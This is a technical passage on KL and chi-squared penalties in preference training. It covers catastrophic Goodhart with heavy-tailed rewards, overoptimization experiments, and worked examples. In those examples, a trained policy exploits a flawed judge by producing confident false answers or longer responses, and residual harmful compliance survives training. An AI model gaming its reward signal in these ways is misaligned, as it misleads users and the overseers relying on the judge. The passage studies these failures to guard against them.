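The bound limits how far preference training can move a response's probability, whether the move is good or bad. It holds for any judge, right or wrong, because its proof uses only the range of the win probabilities. At the exact equilibrium, it rules out failures that need an extreme shift, but it still allows moderate shifts toward bad responses, which can do a lot of damage.

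### Collapse and new responses

As long as the reference policy is itself random, the lower limit on log ratios prevents the collapse onto a single response that can happen without a penalty. The penalty also preserves variety among equally good responses. Two responses with equal win probabilities have equal log ratios, so if the reference produces one twice as often as the other, the equilibrium policy does too. Without the penalty, a policy can drop one of them without lowering its win probability, and Tang and colleagues give a synthetic example in which unpenalized self-play may do this.

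The loss of variety can still be considerable. If many responses to a prompt are equally likely under the reference, the KL divergence equals the fall in entropy, which can reach 2.7 nats at τ = 0.1. This is equivalent to choosing among one-fifteenth as many equally likely responses. A loss of that size hardly matters for an essay that a model could write in billions of ways, but it matters more for short answers, where a response that always beats its only rival can rise from 6% to 90%. The bound's protection also weakens if the developer keeps replacing the reference with newer policies.

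The guarantee that the equilibrium adds no new responses rules out very little for a language model, which gives almost every text some probability. It is more useful to know how much probability a very unlikely text can gain.

### Runaway scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely when the score has no upper limit. The paper treats a response's score as its true value plus an error. A score is heavy-tailed if, under the reference policy, the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−ax) for every a > 0. For any heavy-tailed score, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference is arbitrarily small.

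To construct this policy, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of all responses that score above t to c/t. Each of these responses is worth at least t, so the average score rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is roughly

(c/t) log(1/P(score > t)).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose the probability of a score above x under the reference policy is x^(−3), so that scores above a million have probability 10^(−18). A policy that raises this probability to one in 10,000 increases the average score by 150. Its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.003 nats, so the penalty at τ = 0.1 is 0.0003. A higher threshold gives a still better result, so no policy is optimal, and the normalizer of the exponential tilt is infinite. If the extreme scores come from errors, the true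 value of the responses hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Using a win probability as the payoff prevents this. Because no response is worth more than 1, the same shift of one in 10,000 can add at most 0.0001 to the payoff, which is less than the penalty of 0.0003. In general, when every score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy with KL divergence d from the reference policy can raise the average score by at most √(d/2).

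The limit has to apply to each response before averaging. Kwa and colleagues point out that passing the average score through a bounded function, such as a sigmoid, does not help, because a few enormous scores can still push the output to the top of the function's range. The preference game averages numbers that are already bounded. Even if the judge computes its preferences from heavy-tailed Bradley–Terry scores, when typical scores are near 1, a response with a score of a million wins hardly more often than one with a score of 20.

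Bounded payoffs also discard information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to seek huge gains or avoid huge losses if its developers clipped its reward. In a preference game, a slightly unhelpful answer and a dangerous one may both lose nearly every comparison with the equilibrium policy. Their log ratios are then almost the same, so training makes both less likely by nearly the same factor.

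How much the protection matters depends on whether real reward models have heavy tails, and the limited evidence suggests that they may not. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal, which means light tails. Its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token strings that Starling scored highly. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would gain only 0.026 in average score, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. They could search only a tiny part of the space of possible strings, and later reward models may differ.

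That string also shows where the bound is effective. Its log probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. The equilibrium could raise this by at most 7.7 nats at τ = 0.1, and by less than 1,000 even at τ = 0.001, so the string would remain practically impossible. Paulus and colleagues expect this effect in AdvGame, with the KL terms keeping both players close to readable text. The argument is sound for any one unreadable string, but all unreadable strings together have a much higher reference probability, which a developer would have to measure before relying on the bound.

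### A flaw the judge rewards

Many flaws are neither rare nor extreme. Suppose that 5% of the reference policy's answers contain a confident false statement, that the judge prefers such an answer to a sound one with probability 0.9, and that two answers of the same kind are each preferred with probability 0.5. At τ = 0.1, the odds of a flawed answer rise by a factor of e^((0.9 − 0.5)/0.1) = e^4 ≈ 55, from 1:19 to 2.87:1, so the equilibrium policy gives flawed answers 74% of the time.

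The log ratio of a flawed answer is 2.7 nats, far below the bound of 10. The trained model would also pass every check. The slope between win probabilities and log ratios is exactly 1/τ, and the two KL divergences add up to the required 2.8 nats. According to the judge, the trained policy beats the reference in 78% of comparisons. If careful readers prefer sound answers to flawed ones with probability 0.9, they would favor the trained policy in only 22% of comparisons.

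The usual defense of the penalty, that a judge makes fewer mistakes near the reference, is weak here. If both responses in a pair come from the reference, nearly one pair in ten contains exactly one flawed answer, so the judge's training data could include thousands of such pairs. The judge may have learned the error from people who like confident answers, and more comparisons from them would not correct it.

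A larger τ would reduce the damage, but it would reduce legitimate improvement equally, because the KL penalty depends only on the two policies and not on whether a preference is correct. Keeping the flaw below 10% in this example requires τ of at least 0.54. At that value, a genuinely better kind of answer that starts at 5% and wins with probability 0.9 would also rise only to 10%.

The penalty protects well against flaws that are rare to begin with, as long as τ is not too small. This table shows how often the equilibrium produces the flaw in the same two-response game.

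| Flaw's share under the reference | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.5% | 74% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 36% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.22% | 5.2% | 75% | over 99.9% |
| One in a million | 0.00022% | 0.0055% | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

At τ = 0.01, answers that the judge wrongly prefers come to dominate the policy's output, even if they make up only one in a million of the reference policy's answers. Many published experiments used values of τ this small or smaller.

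### Harmful responses that remain

The lower limit is a problem when the reference policy already does something harmful. Suppose the reference policy complies with a certain dangerous request 2% of the time, and the judge always prefers a refusal. At τ = 0.1, the equilibrium policy must keep at least 1/148 of that probability, so it still complies about once in 7,400 attempts. If the judge prefers refusals with probability 0.9, the equilibrium policy keeps at least 1/55 of the original probability and complies about once in 2,700 attempts.

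A smaller τ allows training to remove more of the behavior, but it also allows more growth elsewhere. Reducing the 2% to one in a million requires a 20,000-fold reduction, so τ can be at most 0.0505. On another prompt, the same τ would let a rare response become up to 20 million times as likely. In general, a τ that permits an r-fold reduction permits growth by a factor of about

r²/(2 log r).

A developer who wants to remove a harmful behavior without allowing other rare behaviors to spread can change the reference policy first. If supervised training makes the behavior ten times rarer in the reference, the lower and upper bounds on its equilibrium probability both fall by a factor of ten. The developer can then use a larger τ in the game. This only works for behaviors the developer has already found.

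### Overoptimization in experiments

Overoptimization occurs when further training improves a model on the training objective but makes it worse by an outside standard. IPO and preference games have bounded objectives, so one might expect them to avoid it.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested IPO, DPO and SLiC, a loss that falls to zero once the winner's log ratio exceeds the loser's by a set margin. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using seven regularization strengths. They then used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. For all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference grew. When the penalty was weak, the 6.9-billion-parameter models usually did best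 after training on a quarter of the data and then got worse.

IPO was less prone to this decline than DPO or SLiC, and it generally reached a lower KL divergence at the same setting. The largest IPO model showed little or no overoptimization, but the smallest model declined almost immediately under every loss. This is moderate evidence that a bounded objective helps, but such an objective is clearly not sufficient, even with a penalty, when a model trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Missing comparisons are one likely reason. In a toy problem with a single comparison, Rafailov and colleagues found that all three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

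They also fitted the win rates with a formula from earlier work on reward models,

d(a − b log d), where d = √KL(π, π_ref),

and a and b are constants. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), beyond which more divergence lowers quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, although a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. The peak depends on the model and the data, so a developer cannot calculate it from τ. Nothing in the derivation of the bound places the peak near 1/τ either.

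In the 2026 self-play experiments of Tang and colleagues, the unpenalized method's performance declined after the third round, even though the method collected new comparisons in every round and used win probabilities as payoffs. Fresh data and bounded payoffs were therefore not enough without a pull toward the reference policy. The researchers suspect errors in their small preference model, but they did not measure those errors. Adding the usual KL penalty raised the AlpacaEval win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 38.8% to 43.7%. Replacing the 0.4-billion-parameter preference model with one of 8 billion parameters then added only 0.44 points. Either the penalty had already prevented most of the damage, or the two preference models shared the same errors.

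A penalized model can still exploit a simple preference, such as one for longer responses. After three rounds, Tang and colleagues' best penalized Mistral-7B model wrote responses 36% longer than the original model's, compared with 29% for the unpenalized one. Raising the weight of the usual KL penalty made responses longer still. Some of the extra length may be useful, since the length-adjusted win rate also rose, but the penalty did not keep length near its reference value.

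Rafailov and colleagues found a related pattern in DPO, where response length explained more of the variation in log ratios for small models and for models with a tight KL budget. They suggest that a model that can change only a little learns simple features. If so, a stronger penalty reduces the total shift but increases the share of it that comes from features such as length. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but did not prevent overoptimization.

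### A tighter limit from the chi-squared divergence

A different penalty can make the upper limit much stricter. The chi-squared divergence is the average squared change in the probability ratio over responses drawn from the reference:

χ²(π, π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) (ρ(y) − 1)², where ρ(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y).

Suppose a player pays τ/2 times this divergence instead of τ times the KL divergence. At the best reply, all responses with positive probability must offer the same marginal payoff, so p(y) − τ(ρ(y) − 1) equals some constant λ. Solving for the ratio gives

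ρ(y) = max(0, 1 + (p(y) − λ)/τ).

The ratio now grows linearly with the win probability instead of exponentially. Its average over the reference must be 1, which requires λ to be at least the average of p(y) over the reference. Since p(y) lies between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed

1 + 1/τ.

At τ = 0.1 this is 11, compared with e^10 ≈ 22,026 for the KL penalty. The exact KL maximum for antisymmetric games is about 2,200, which is still 200 times 11.

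The two penalties differ most on rare responses. In an earlier example, a response's probability rose from one in a million to one in a thousand. The KL divergence was only 0.006 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 1. The change can add at most 0.001 to the payoff. At τ = 0.1, the KL penalty is 0.0006, so the change could be worthwhile, but the chi-squared penalty is 0.05, which is more than the change can add.

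Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the chi-squared divergence also measures the right kind of risk. If a judge has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference's responses, its average error on the responses of π is at most

ε √(1 + χ²(π, π_ref)).

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees that the judge's accuracy carries over to the new policy. A small KL divergence does not guarantee this by itself, because it can let the probability of rare responses rise by a large factor, and the judge's data may not cover those responses.

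One of their examples shows how the KL and chi-squared penalties differ. With n = 1,000 in their construction, the reference policy produces a safe response A half the time and a bad response B once in 2,000 samples. A's true reward is 0.5 and B's is 0, but the dataset happens to contain no B, and the fitted reward model wrongly gives B a reward of 1. At a regularization strength of 0.05, the KL-penalized solution produces B 96% of the time, even though B's log ratio is 7.6 nats, well within the limit of 20. The chi-squared-penalized solution produces B about 0.6% of the time and A nearly always.

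The pure chi-squared penalty can set a probability to exactly zero. At τ = 0.1, it would remove the 2% of harmful answers in the earlier example, but it could also remove a useful behavior that the judge dislikes. Huang and colleagues add a KL term with the same weight to keep every probability positive. The sum ρ(y) + log ρ(y) then replaces the log ratio in the equation for the optimal policy, and its spread is at most 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, no response can become more than 8.8 times as likely as under the reference policy, or less than about 1/8,100 as likely.

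Huang and colleagues' training method, χPO, replaces the log ratio in the DPO loss with this sum and clips extreme differences between the winning and losing responses. They compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model as the policy and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates against a fixed baseline, averaged over three runs.

| Regularization strength | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
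|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a weak penalty and long training far better. Its best result was not clearly better than DPO's, since the difference of 0.7 points is smaller than the standard errors. The comparison also says little about the KL penalty in preference games. DPO has no finite target when one response always wins, and χPO clips its differences, so the choice of divergence may explain only part of the gap.

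A better penalty cannot make up for comparisons missing from the data. Huang and colleagues construct two games in which the reference covers an equilibrium policy well, with no response more than twice as likely under that policy as under the reference. Even though the learner knows that one of two preference models is correct, for every learning method there is an opponent in one of the games that beats the learned policy in at least 53% of comparisons on average, no matter how much data the reference generates. The data include comparisons between the equilibrium's responses and common opponents, but not the missing response that could beat them.

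### The case for the KL penalty

Comparing the two upper limits at the same τ makes KL look worse than it is, because the chi-squared penalty can also limit moderate increases more strongly. With the judge that rewards confident false statements, the flaw rises from 5% to 24% under a chi-squared penalty at τ = 0.1, and to 74% under a KL penalty at the same τ. Raising the KL penalty to τ = 0.223 also gives 24%, and no response can then become more than about 19 times as likely. The chi-squared limit is 11, so most of its apparent advantage disappears. The chi-squared penalty also protects less against losses, since it can remove a response that the KL penalty would preserve.

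The chi-squared penalty's advantage over the KL penalty is larger when training is meant to change common behavior a lot. Raising a kind of response from 5% to 74% with the same preferences requires τ = 0.027 under the chi-squared penalty. This limits growth in a response's probability to a factor of 37, while the KL penalty allows a factor of 2,200.

But rare responses are sometimes good ones. Suppose the reference solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and the judge always prefers a correct solution. At τ = 0.1, the KL equilibrium solves the problem 12.9% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for the chi-squared equilibrium. A developer can lower τ to speed up learning, but that also loosens the limit on rare harmful responses.

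In a continuous ranking, the chi-squared equilibrium is the same policy that IPO finds when the reference is the opponent. At τ = 0.1, it matches the KL equilibrium's win rate over the reference but loses to the KL equilibrium in 71% of comparisons. The extra movement under KL therefore produces a stronger policy if the ranking is correct.

KL is also easier to use with long responses, because the divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences of its tokens. For chi-squared divergence, 1 + χ² multiplies across independent tokens. If 200 independent tokens each have 1 + χ² = 1.05, the whole response has 1 + χ² = 1.05^200 ≈ 17,000, while its KL divergence is only about 5 nats. Nash-MD also depends on KL, because its geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference comes from that divergence.

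Learning guarantees are no longer a reason to choose KL, since Lee and colleagues' proof of fast learning also covers the chi-squared divergence. They mention another option, Tsallis entropy, which favors policies that use only a few responses.

Tang and colleagues compared several penalties in self-play, using Mistral-7B. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much 16 responses to the same prompt overlap, so a lower score means more variety. The reversed KL divergence is KL(π_ref, π).

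| Penalty | AlpacaEval win rate after round 3 | Self-BLEU after round 1 | Self-BLEU after round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 0.751 | 0.758 |
| Chi-squared | 30.0% | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| Usual KL | 34.2% | 0.747 | 0.691 |
| Usual and reversed KL | 35.4% | 0.747 | 0.714 |

The usual KL penalty did better than chi-squared on both measures. The increase in variety is surprising because theory predicts only that a penalty slows the loss of variety. Tang and colleagues suggest that the reference policy produces several distinct kinds of good answer and that the penalty pulls the trained model back toward them. The experiment covered one base model, one preference model and three rounds, and measured average quality. It is good evidence that KL can be the better penalty for winning comparisons, but it did not test how often rare, harmful responses appear, where the chi-squared limit has its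 clearest advantage.
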